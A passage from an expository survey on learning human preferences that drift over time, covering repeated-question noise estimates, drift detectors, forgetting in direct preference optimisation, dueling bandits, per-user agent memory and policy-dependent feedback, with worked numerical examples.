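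The study covered little more than a week, and its participants were laypeople judging hypothetical patients. Real decisions or longer periods might produce larger changes. Only 132 people completed all five sessions, and they may have been unusually careful or unusually willing to click through a paid survey, so dropout could bias the results in either direction.

### Asking the same question again

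A developer can separate mistakes from changes by repeating questions both within a session and across sessions. Within a session, the rater's goal probably stays the same, so disagreement between two answers comes from mistakes. Across sessions, it comes from mistakes and changes together. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Measure the noise.** If each answer is wrong with probability ε, two answers in the same session disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability of this is d = 2ε(1 − ε). With an error rate of 10%, d is 18%.
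2. **Add the change.** Let c be the share of questions whose true answer reversed between sessions. If the true answer stayed the same, the recorded answers disagree with probability d. If it reversed, they disagree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − d. The total disagreement across sessions is D = (1 − c)d + c(1 − d).
3. **Solve for the change.** Rearranging gives c = (D − d)/(1 − 2d).

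If answers disagree 18% of the time within a session and 26% across sessions, then the share of preferences that changed between sessions is c = 0.08/0.64 = 12.5%. Subtracting 18% from 26% gives 8%, which is too low because a mistake can make a changed preference look unchanged.

This takes many repeats. With 100 answer pairs of each kind, the margin of error on the 12.5% is about 16 percentage points, so the true figure could be zero. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 5 points. The cup's owner won't answer that many questions, but a company with many raters could pool their answers to estimate an average.

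The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose nothing has changed and the error rate is 10%, but the rater remembers half of their earlier answers from the same session and repeats them. Disagreement within the session falls to 9% while disagreement across sessions stays at 18%, so the formula gives a false estimate that 11% of true answers reversed. Spacing out the repeated questions and swapping the options' positions makes the rater less likely to answer from memory. If the rater misreads a question the same way every time, repeating it won't reveal the error.

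The error rate must be constant too. If it rises from 10% in the first session to 20% in the second, answers disagree across sessions 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of the time, as in the main example, even if no true answer has reversed. Repeating questions within both sessions would reveal the higher error rate, because answers within the second session would disagree 32% of the time instead of 18%.

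The direction of the reversals is another check. If neither the true answers nor the error rate have changed, switches from one answer to the other should be as common as switches back. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. Five reversals by the owner that all favour clearance could still plausibly be chance (p = 0.06), but six would be significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.03).

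*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) applies this test to two annotators who marked sentences they found annoying. Each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice, and they gave the same label both times to 61 and 67 of them. One switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, as one would expect from noise. The other switched to it twice and never away from it, which is too few switches to show anything. The repeated items alone would not have shown that this annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of items rose from 5.6% to 10% between two batches labelled on different days, while staying flat within each batch.

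Other studies that used repeats found very different levels of stability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% for preferences they had called strong and 59% for slight ones. People who never changed their minds but chose wrongly 20% of the time would also match their earlier choices 68% of the time, and the study had no repeats within a session to rule this out. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of model answers on a five-point scale, and no repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point.

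*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios about robot behaviour for every participant, and gives more weight to people who answer them consistently. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but also that of anyone who changed their mind between the two answers.

Some answers are inconsistent because the rater never had a preference, rather than because they made a mistake or changed their mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes a person who rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper examines 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. It attributes 25 of these to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. These proportions are rough, since the classification relied partly on whether the exchange seemed to offer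 anything to have a preference about.

Such inconsistencies do not always cancel out. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the others did. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

A final check is to train on older answers and test on the most recent ones. Suppose a utility function captures the old preferences perfectly, and people answer wrongly 10% of the time. The function agrees with 90% of the old answers. If the true preference then reverses on 12.5% of questions, the function agrees with only 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 80% of the new answers. But accuracy can also fall because the questions have become harder, for example when an improved robot shows motions of similar quality. Testing on the same questions each time avoids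 this problem.

### Change detectors and their false alarms

Developers can also monitor how often new answers contradict the model's predictions, but testing repeatedly for a change makes a false alarm more likely. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) calculates that 81 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 98.4% chance of raising at least one. Change detectors are methods designed for continuous monitoring.

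One of the oldest is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, from 1954. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, explain that it is mathematically equivalent to what machine learning researchers call the Page–Hinkley test. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes after each answer:

S ← max(0, S + x − μ − K)

Here x is 1 if the answer contradicts the model and 0 otherwise, and μ is the normal rate of contradictions. K is half the increase the developer wants to detect. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold H.

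To detect a rise in contradictions from 10% to 20%, as in the example above, the developer sets μ = 0.1 and K = 0.05. Each contradiction then adds 0.85 to the total, and each expected answer subtracts 0.15, though the total can't fall below zero. With H = 3, four contradictions in a row trigger an alarm. After a real rise to 20%, the total grows by only 0.05 per answer on average, so detection usually takes several dozen answers. False alarms would occur roughly every few hundred answers. A higher threshold makes them rarer but delays detection.

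This version gives every contradiction the same weight, so harder questions can trigger it. With a Bradley–Terry model, the developer can correct for this by replacing μ with the predicted chance of a contradiction for each question. A contradiction on a close call then counts for less than one on an easy question. Franck and colleagues' own chart also compares predicted probabilities with outcomes, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

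Detectors vary greatly in reliability. Oda (2026), in *What Changed*, tested several on simulated streams of 20,000 examples. The Page–Hinkley test had a false-alarm rate of 13%, compared with 65% for DDM, another method that monitors the error rate. ADWIN's rate was 18%, but it missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. When Oda made the Page–Hinkley test strict enough to avoid all false alarms, it missed every change in that type of stream.

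Methods that monitor errors also raised alarms when only the mix of questions had changed. Oda's alternative measures changes in the questions separately from changes in how the answers depend on them. It had no false alarms or misses in 40 runs, but took 500 to 1,650 examples to detect a change.

How often a drift detector raises false alarms also depends on the model it monitors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, ran DDM on the same stream with different classifiers. False alarms were on average about 238,000 examples apart with one classifier and about 1,400 apart with another. They also compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones. This is a concern for preference learning because people's tastes may change slowly.

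If the answers are already in a log, we can look for changes afterwards using the whole record. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, developed algorithms that search a record of comparisons for the points at which the utilities in a Bradley–Terry model changed. They assume that the utilities stay constant between these points.

Contradictions can increase because the rater's preference has changed or because the rater has become careless, and an error-based detector raises an alarm in either case. After an alarm, the developer can ask some of the old questions again, twice each in one session. If the two new answers agree with each other as often as before but differ more often from the old ones, the preference has probably changed. If the new answers disagree with each other much more often than before, the rater is probably making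 more mistakes.

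## Following preferences that change over time

The direct update counts every correction equally, whether the owner made it this morning or last year. This is reasonable if the true weights stay the same, as the regret bound assumes. But Keswani and colleagues found that people's judgements can shift within days. An answer that was right when the rater gave it can later mislead the robot.

### The regret bound when the true weights move

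Let w*(t) be the true weights in round t, and measure each round's regret against the best trajectory under those weights. Now pick any fixed weights w̄ for comparison. The earlier proof needs only small changes:

1. The length of the robot's weights after T rounds is still at most 2R√T, because that step never uses the true weights.
2. The correction in round t gains w*(t)·d(t) in true utility. This equals w̄·d(t) plus (w*(t) − w̄)·d(t).
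3. Over all rounds, the first parts add up to the inner product of w̄ and the robot's final weights, which is at most 2R√T × ‖w̄‖.
4. Each second part is at most 2R × ‖w*(t) − w̄‖, because d(t) is no longer than 2R.
5. As before, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack.

Dividing by αT gives

average regret ≤ 2R‖w̄‖/(α√T) + (2R/α) × (average distance of w*(t) from w̄) + (Σ ξ)/(αT).

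More data does not shrink the middle term. Suppose the owner puts a lid on the cup every other day, so that the true weights alternate between (1, 2) and (2, 1). With w̄ = (1.5, 1.5), the average distance between the true weights and w̄ is 0.71. If R and α are both 1, the middle term stays at 1.4 however long the robot trains, which is about a third of the most the robot could lose in one round.

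For a single lasting change, this bound is too pessimistic. We can also group the same sum by the moments at which the true weights move. Each move adds at most its own distance times the length of the robot's weights at that moment, which is never more than 2R√T. If P is the total distance that the true weights travel, then

average regret ≤ 2R(‖final w*‖ + P)/(α√T) + (Σ ξ)/(αT).

If the owner buys a lid once and keeps using it, P is 1.41. The first term is then 63% larger than without the change, but it still shrinks as T grows. With the alternating lid, P grows in proportion to T, so only the first bound is useful. The direct update can therefore handle a few lasting changes, though it may take a long time to adapt to each.

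### Inertia and forgetting

The number of corrections the robot needs to follow a changed preference depends on how large its weights have become. Suppose they have reached (20, 40), and the owner now wants A = (3, 0) rather than C = (0, 3) in Task 1. Each correction adds (3, −3). After three corrections the weights are (29, 31) and the robot still shows C. The fourth changes them to (32, 28), and the robot shows A. Starting from (200, 400), it would need 34 corrections.

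Exponential forgetting reduces this inertia by multiplying the old weights by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, before each update. With γ = 0.5, the first update halves (20, 40) to (10, 20) and adds the correction (3, −3) to give (13, 17). The second gives (9.5, 5.5), so the robot now shows A after two corrections. Halving the weights alone leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes the next correction count for more.

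The same is true of mistakes. If the owner's preferences haven't changed but they wrongly choose A twice in a row, the robot with forgetting switches to A as well. Without forgetting, its weights would be (26, 34) and it would still show C. A smaller γ makes the robot quicker to follow a real change and easier to mislead:

| γ | Corrections needed to switch from C to A, starting at (20, 40) |
|---|---|
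| 1 (no forgetting) | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 |

No choice of γ can separate the two cases, so the robot still needs other evidence, such as repeated questions.

It is safer for the robot to forget only when the owner corrects it, because under the direct update it learns nothing from acceptance. If it halved its weights in every round, ten accepted rounds would shrink (20, 40) to about (0.02, 0.04). A single mistake would then be enough to reverse the choice, even though the owner had just approved it ten times.

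Forgetting has a cost even when preferences are stable. The proof's first step now limits the squared length of the weights to 4R²/(1 − γ²). Carrying this through the other steps gives a learning term that no longer falls to zero but levels off at

(2R‖w*‖/α) × √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)).

The ordinary bound reaches this value after (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 3 rounds for γ = 0.5, 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. In this sense, a robot with γ = 0.9 never has more than 19 rounds' worth of experience.

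### Windows, restarts and models of change

Forgetting is one of four common ways to handle old answers:

| Method | What happens to old answers | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | They count fully up to a set age, then not at all | The window is shorter than the time since the last change | Wastes data when nothing has changed |
| Restart | The learner discards them all at once | Changes are rare, abrupt and easy to detect | A false alarm erases everything |
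| Exponential forgetting | They count for less and less | Nobody knows when changes will happen | Old answers still pull the estimate back |
| Model of change | The learner keeps them and corrects for their age | Preferences change in a regular way | A wrong model introduces new errors |

Suppose, for example, that the owner's true weight on clearance rises evenly from 1 to 2 over 100 days. Averaging over all the days gives about 1.5, averaging over the last 20 days gives about 1.9, and exponential forgetting with γ = 0.95 per day gives about 1.8. All three lag behind the true weight because even recent answers are slightly out of date. A learner that estimates the trend can project the old answers forward and get close to 2.

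*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) tests this idea on a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. The simulation had five options, and the weights that determined their rewards drifted in straight lines for 2,000 rounds. A method that moved past observations along the estimated drift had the lowest regret in eight of ten runs. Restarting every 400 rounds did worst, with a jump in regret after each restart. Exponential forgetting did worse than a sliding window because it gave old data less weight without correcting it. These results are a best case for the winning method because the drift was exactly the kind it assumes.

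Other changes are more like moods. Bıyık gives the example of a driver who normally prefers a cautious style but becomes impatient after another car cuts in. The model in the thesis has a separate reward function for each mode, such as calm or aggressive, and also learns how people move between modes. The probability of switching to a mode is proportional to a prior, set by the designer, for how natural the switch is, multiplied by a number that depends on what the person has just experienced.

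Suppose the prior gives a calm cup owner an 80% chance of staying calm and a 20% chance of becoming hurried. After the owner watches a very slow motion, the utility of being hurried is 2 higher than that of being calm. The logistic function turns this difference into 88% for hurried and 12% for calm. Multiplying these by the prior and rescaling gives a 65% chance that the owner is now hurried.

Ordinary comparisons can't reveal such a pattern, because each question is separate and a change of mode between questions looks like noise. Bıyık therefore asks questions in sequences. The person first watches a short scene that sets the mood, then chooses between possible continuations. The next question starts where the chosen continuation ended, so the learner can infer how one experience affects the next choice. The model assumes known features, a fixed number of modes, and a mode that stays the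 same within each question.

### How quickly a learner can follow

Researchers studying dueling bandits have worked out how much regret changing preferences must cause. In each round, the learner picks two of K options and sees which one wins. The currently best option would beat each of the two with some probability, and the regret for the round is the average amount by which these probabilities exceed 50%. If the best option would beat the first pick 70% of the time and the second 60% of the time, the regret is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. Regret measured against the best option in each round is called dynamic regret, and it is harder to keep low than regret measured against the single option that was best overall.

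*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) was among the first papers to study this problem. Its algorithm has two players, each of which picks one of the options and learns to beat the other's choice. Each player keeps a weight for every option and scales it up when the option does well. After each round, the algorithm also adds a small share of the total weight to every option, so an option that has lost for a long time can still recover.

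If the best option changes S times in T rounds, total regret is of the order of √(SKT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If preferences change gradually, it is of the order of V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the sum of the largest changes in any preference probability from each round to the next. No algorithm can improve on either rate in general, but the developer has to know S or V in advance to achieve them. If S is unknown, the guarantee weakens to S√(KT).

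Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study preferences that stay constant within segments and change abruptly between them. Their Beat the Winner Reset algorithm does not require the number of segments or rounds in advance. Its guarantee is for weak regret, which counts only the better of the two chosen options. They also propose two methods that use a window of comparisons to detect changes and can be combined with any existing dueling bandit algorithm.

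*ANACONDA* (2022) argues that assuming the amount of change is known is highly impractical. It also argues that counting every change in preferences is too pessimistic, since many changes hardly matter. If the owner starts to prefer the middle motion to the direct one but the wide motion remains the best, the robot doesn't need to adapt.

Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, count only significant shifts in preferences. An option becomes unsafe when its total regret over some stretch of n rounds reaches √(Kn), where K is the number of options. A significant shift happens when every option has become unsafe since the last significant shift. As long as one option is still safe, the learner could in principle have stayed with it without losing much.

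Whether a learner can benefit from this depends on how the preferences are structured. Suk and Agarwal construct an example with three options in which a coin toss in each round decides whether the first or the third is best. The best option always beats the worst, while the second option almost ties with both and is therefore safe. But every comparison comes out 50:50 on average, so the learner can't tell which option is safe. Any algorithm has regret of at least T/8 in some version of this example, even though no significant shift ever occurs.

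Their own algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that the options have an order and that the gaps between them fit together. The gap between the first and third options must be at least as large as each of the two smaller gaps, but no larger than their sum. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both conditions. The table compares the growth rates for three options and 10,000 rounds with ten changes, writing L for the number of significant shifts:

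| Method | Total regret, leaving out constants and logarithms | Number of changes known? | All ten significant | Two significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta | √(SKT) | Yes | 548 | 548 |
| Saha and Gupta | S√(KT) | No | 1,732 | 1,732 |
| *ANACONDA* | K√(LT) | No | 949 | 424 |
| Suk and Agarwal | √(KLT) | No | 548 | 245 |

These figures show how the guarantees grow but don't predict the actual regret. Suk and Agarwal's full bound also contains the cube of log T, which is about 780 here. Regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 5,000, so the bound isn't useful until T is much larger.

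If the preferences contain cycles, there may be no option that beats all the others. One can then judge each option by its Borda score, which is its average chance of beating the others. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) proves optimal rates for a version of this measure, improving on earlier bounds that required knowing how much the preferences change.

All these methods learn about a fixed list of options, so they don't suit a robot with infinitely many motions. A learner with feature weights can generalise between motions, but most of the theory for changing weights assumes that the learner sees rewards rather than comparisons. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) lists the known guarantees. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the number of features, the best guarantee for ten abrupt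 changes in 10,000 rounds is a regret of about 320 with restarts and 1,000 with forgetting. For weights that drift a total distance of 10, it is about 1,000 with restarts and 1,800 with forgetting.

These restarts happen when the algorithm detects a change, which may explain why they look so much better than the restarts every 400 rounds in the drift simulation. However, their guarantee covers only a fixed set of actions, and they can require a very large amount of computation. Most methods that forget also have to reprocess their old data in every round. Lee and Oh's own method updates a running estimate and a matrix that records how much it has learned about each combination of features, then discards the observation, so the computation per round stays constant over time, as it does for the direct update.

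### Forgetting in direct preference optimisation

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply exponential forgetting to language models. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), learns from a log in which each preference has a date. It assumes a time-dependent version of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater chooses the preferred answer at time t) = σ(U(preferred, t) − U(other, t)).

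The aim is to learn the utility at the present time T, while the log covers times 1 to T − 1. The loss treats every answer as if the rater had given it today but gives older answers less weight:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h).

Here h is the difference in implied utility between the preferred answer and the other one, calculated from the policy's probabilities as in ordinary DPO. An answer from the latest time step has a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. Each term's gradient shrinks by the same factor as its weight. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

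Suppose the log has 100 time steps with equally many answers in each, and the preferences change after step 80. Only 20% of the answers reflect the new preferences. With γ = 0.95, the weights of the last 20 steps add up to (1 − 0.95²⁰)/0.05 = 12.8, and those of all 100 steps to (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)/0.05 = 19.9. The new preferences therefore have about 65% of the weight. The result depends heavily on when the change happened:

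| Last step before the change | Share of answers that are new | Share of weight with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 93% |
| 65 | 35% | 84% |
| 80 | 20% | 65% |
| 95 | 5% | 23% |

If the change happened after step 95, the outdated answers would still outweigh the new ones. A smaller γ would fix this but leave less data to learn from. Even if preferences never change, with γ = 0.95 the weighted log is only about as informative as 39 equally weighted steps.

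Son and colleagues prove a regret bound for policies whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of d features. Let n be the number of comparisons, and B an upper limit on the total distance that the true weights travel. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order of

d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4).

Halving the regret given by this formula takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas four times as many are enough at the usual rate of n^(−1/2) for fixed preferences. Quadrupling the drift B doubles the regret. The formula isn't meant for B close to zero, where it would give almost no regret even with very little data.

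The proof splits the error into a learning part, which comes from limited and noisy data, and a tracking part, which comes from the drift. Faster forgetting reduces the tracking part but increases the learning part. To balance them, the theorem sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so the developer has to know B. The theorem also assumes that every time step contributes a similar amount of data and that the reference policy's answers vary in every feature.

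This theorem is from the May preprint. The abstract of the version published at ICML in July 2025 has the same method and main findings, but adds that the theory covers drift whose exact nature is unknown. In the preprint, the timing and direction of the drift can be unknown, but the limit on its total size must be known.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on a small artificial problem with eight weights and 16 possible actions. The log had 20 comparisons for each of 100 time steps. The true weights stayed constant for the first third, moved gradually to new values in the second, and then stayed there. Reward accuracy on new comparisons was above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The true weights moved a distance of about 3.1, so the theorem would give a γ of about 0.94, which is within this range.

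Ordinary DPO did worst. DPO with a sliding window eventually did about as well as NS-DPO when the window covered the last 33 steps, during which preferences were constant, but it needed more training steps. It did worse with longer windows, which included outdated answers. In this test, NS-DPO's forgetting was easier to tune than the window's length.

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with artificial drift:

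- **Global opinions.** The "rater" gradually changed from the average opinion in the United States to that in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The 10,000 comparisons included only answers on which the two countries clearly differed.
- **UltraFeedback.** The labels came from one reward model up to step 50, 65 or 80, and from another one afterwards. The researchers also varied the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%.
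- **Helpfulness and harmlessness.** The labels first favoured helpful answers and later safe ones, with either a sudden or a gradual change. There were 15,000 training comparisons.

On global opinions, NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped ordinary DPO, so the model did not learn on its own to give recent answers more weight.

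On the other two datasets, NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the change was late and affected most comparisons. If every preference reverses after step 80, then 80% of the labels are out of date, and DPO learns the old preferences. The weighting reduces the outdated share to 35%, so the new preferences win. When no more than 70% of the preferences changed, DPO did about as well as NS-DPO. For the gradual change from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO was ahead by more than 10 points. (The printed formula for this change runs the transition backwards, presumably by mistake.)

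For the helpfulness test, the researchers chose NS-DPO's γ using the time step of the change, c, which a developer wouldn't know. They set γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − c). For a change after step 80, γ is about 0.77, and the outdated answers keep only about 0.5% of the weight, which is almost the same as deleting them. The experiment shows how well forgetting can work with the right γ, but not how to choose γ for a real log. The UltraFeedback result is more convincing in this respect, because γ was 0.95 regardless of when the change happened.

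All the drift in these experiments was simulated, and it was much cleaner than the changes that studies of real people have found. The labels switched from one consistent standard to another, without a rise in careless mistakes that forgetting might amplify. Son and colleagues measured only reward accuracy, which does not always predict behaviour, and didn't test whether people would prefer what the models wrote.

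When the UltraFeedback labels didn't change, NS-DPO did as well as DPO. Son and colleagues conclude that it is safe to use when nobody knows whether preferences have drifted. That may depend on having plenty of data, since forgetting older labels leaves less to learn from. Research on recommendation systems gives their conclusion some support, however. In *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021) designed a system for changing tastes and were surprised to find that it also beat systems designed for fixed tastes when tastes stayed the same.

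### Agents that remember each user

Gradual forgetting is a slow way to learn that someone now prefers Sprite to Coke. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, give an agent based on a language model a separate memory for each user, made up of short notes such as "favourite drink: Coke". The agent works in three steps:

1. It looks for relevant notes. If a request is ambiguous and it finds none, it asks the user a question and saves the answer.
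2. It acts on the request and the notes.
3. If the user corrects the result, a language model decides whether the correction contains a lasting preference and turns it into a note. If there is already a very similar note, the agent merges the two into an updated version. Otherwise it adds a new one.

An agent that asks questions only before acting can't discover that a preference has changed, because it has no reason to ask about a preference it has already noted. Liang and colleagues prove that without feedback after acting, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even if preferences change only once. With such feedback, the expected number of errors grows only with the number of changes, since the agent makes one mistake after each change and then corrects its note.

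Asking questions before acting reduces a different kind of error, mistakes on ambiguous requests. If each question has m equally informative answers, k questions reduce these errors by a factor of about m^k. For 300 ambiguous requests, asking two questions with three possible answers each leaves roughly 300/9 = 33 errors.

The proof assumes that a correction is always right and tells the agent everything it needs to know. An agent that replaces a note after one correction forgets as fast as possible, so a careless correction could erase an accurate note. But that error affects only the one note, whereas a mistaken answer about the cup also changes the robot's choices in other tasks. The notes can also record exceptions, such as that a user prefers tea when sleepy.

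Liang and colleagues tested the agent on simulated users, 40 for household robot tasks and 20 for online shopping. The agent first learned each user's preferences, and the researchers tested it on new tasks without feedback. They then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and ran a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed correctly:

| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
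|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, questions before acting only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, corrections after acting only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, because it kept acting on outdated notes. But in the shopping tasks, the same agent improved to 56%, twice the figure for the agent with no memory. This is consistent with the theory, which covers only tasks in which the agent sees nothing to ask about. The shopping agent may still have had questions to ask, because choosing a product depends on many features.

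Most of the benefit came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final score by 3.4 points in shopping but only 0.5 in the robot tasks, which is within the margin of error. Questions did help the agent avoid mistakes early in learning.

The simulated users always answered according to a written profile, and the shopping corrections came from a program that named the exact feature that was wrong. Each user's preferences also changed only once. A real person might say only "not that one", or complain on a bad day about something they usually like.

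### Adapting from examples in the prompt

A language model can also adapt to a few examples in its input without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. A reward model that works this way could follow a change in preferences if the developer included the rater's most recent comparisons in each input. Those comparisons would act as a very short sliding window.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* trains such models on many raters and tests them on new ones. In the paper's simplified model, the prediction depends on an average of the feature differences, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the rater's answer. This average does not grow in proportion to the rater's weights, because a rater who already chooses one option 99% of the time can hardly choose it more often. The model then applies a fixed linear formula, which can't correct this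 distortion for every rater, even with unlimited examples. Dividing by response time, as in the drift-diffusion model, removes the distortion, and the same formula then works for every rater.

The paper's proof covers only this one simple type of model, although the paper calls adaptation from comparisons alone fundamentally impossible. With enough data, a developer can still recover the weights by fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the new rater's answers.

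The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated raters and on 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. The table shows how often it predicted choices correctly. In the food test, it saw 16 examples from each new group of people:

| Training | Simulated, familiar type of rater | Simulated, new type | Food choices, familiar type | Food choices, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
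| Choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times made a large difference for new types of simulated rater and a smaller one for real people. With four examples, accuracy on new people was 58.1% without response times and 60.5% with them, so a model that relies on a handful of recent answers will often be wrong. These tests also measure adaptation to a different person rather than to a change in the same person. After a person's preferences changed, the examples would mix old and new preferences until the window contained only answers given since the change.

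## When the learner changes the feedback it receives

Most of the changes described so far came from outside the robot, such as a new lid for the cup, but the robot's own behaviour can also change the feedback. The owner may stop praising a motion once the robot always does it, or learn from a spill what to watch for. An agent can even change what people want, and some training methods reward it for doing so.

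### Praise that fades as the agent improves

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In its first two attempts, it walked through the green squares, took a detour around them or took the shortest permitted route. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. People therefore judged the same first step, and only the dog's history differed:

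| First two attempts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time, which could be due to tiredness. Tiredness can't explain these results, because everyone had watched the same number of attempts.

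MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = Q(action) − V.

V is the total reward the agent can expect from its current policy. Q(action) is the total reward it can expect if it takes this action now and follows its policy afterwards. With the weights (2, 1), the direct, middle and wide motions from the first section have utilities of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2. The middle motion therefore has an advantage of 0.5 if the robot always uses the direct motion, and −0.4 if it always uses the wide one.

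The dog data fit this idea only roughly. A dog that always takes the detour gains no advantage from taking it again, so feedback should be about zero, but people gave −18.3 on average. They seem to have compared the dog with both its past behaviour and the goal they had in mind.

Treating this feedback as a fixed utility can make a robot unlearn good behaviour. Suppose the robot stores the average feedback for each motion. While it normally uses the direct motion, it tries the other two once each and receives 0.5 for the middle one and 0.9 for the wide one, so it adopts the wide motion. The owner now expects the wide motion and gives it 0, which lowers its average to 0.45. The robot then switches to the middle motion, although the owner still likes the wide one best.

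MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + η × f × ∇log π(action).

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. If f equals the advantage, the average update raises the expected reward, for two reasons:

1. By a standard result, the slope of the expected reward is proportional to the average of Q(action) × ∇log π(action).
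2. Replacing Q(action) with Q(action) − V leaves this average unchanged. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so ∇log π(action) averages zero.

The researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. They compared it with TAMER, an older method that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons.

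In another test, the researchers used a rapid series of rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. A single, smaller reward for staying then made it drive forward, because that reward lowered its estimate of how good staying was. One of the researchers did all the training, so these tests don't show how well COACH works with ordinary users.

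The convergence result also has limits. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three.

Comparisons largely avoid this problem, as they do when a rater becomes stricter, because V cancels when one advantage is subtracted from another. Fading praise therefore matters more for ratings than for the direct update, but it can still affect which motions the owner corrects. An owner used to the direct motion may accept the middle one as progress, even though the wide one would be better.

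### Raters who learn while they teach

Suppose the owner says the direct motion is better than the wide one, then reverses that answer after seeing the direct motion splash the laptop. The reversal suggests that the owner cares about the laptop and had underestimated the risk. A learner that forgets old answers would give the first answer less weight without using this information.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies this idea with demonstrations instead of comparisons. An observer watches someone act and tries to infer what they want. In the simplest example, the person chooses between two actions, A and B, and receives an apple or a banana. If each action gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so the observer learns nothing from their choices. But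 a beginner who tries A, gets an apple and tries A again probably likes apples.

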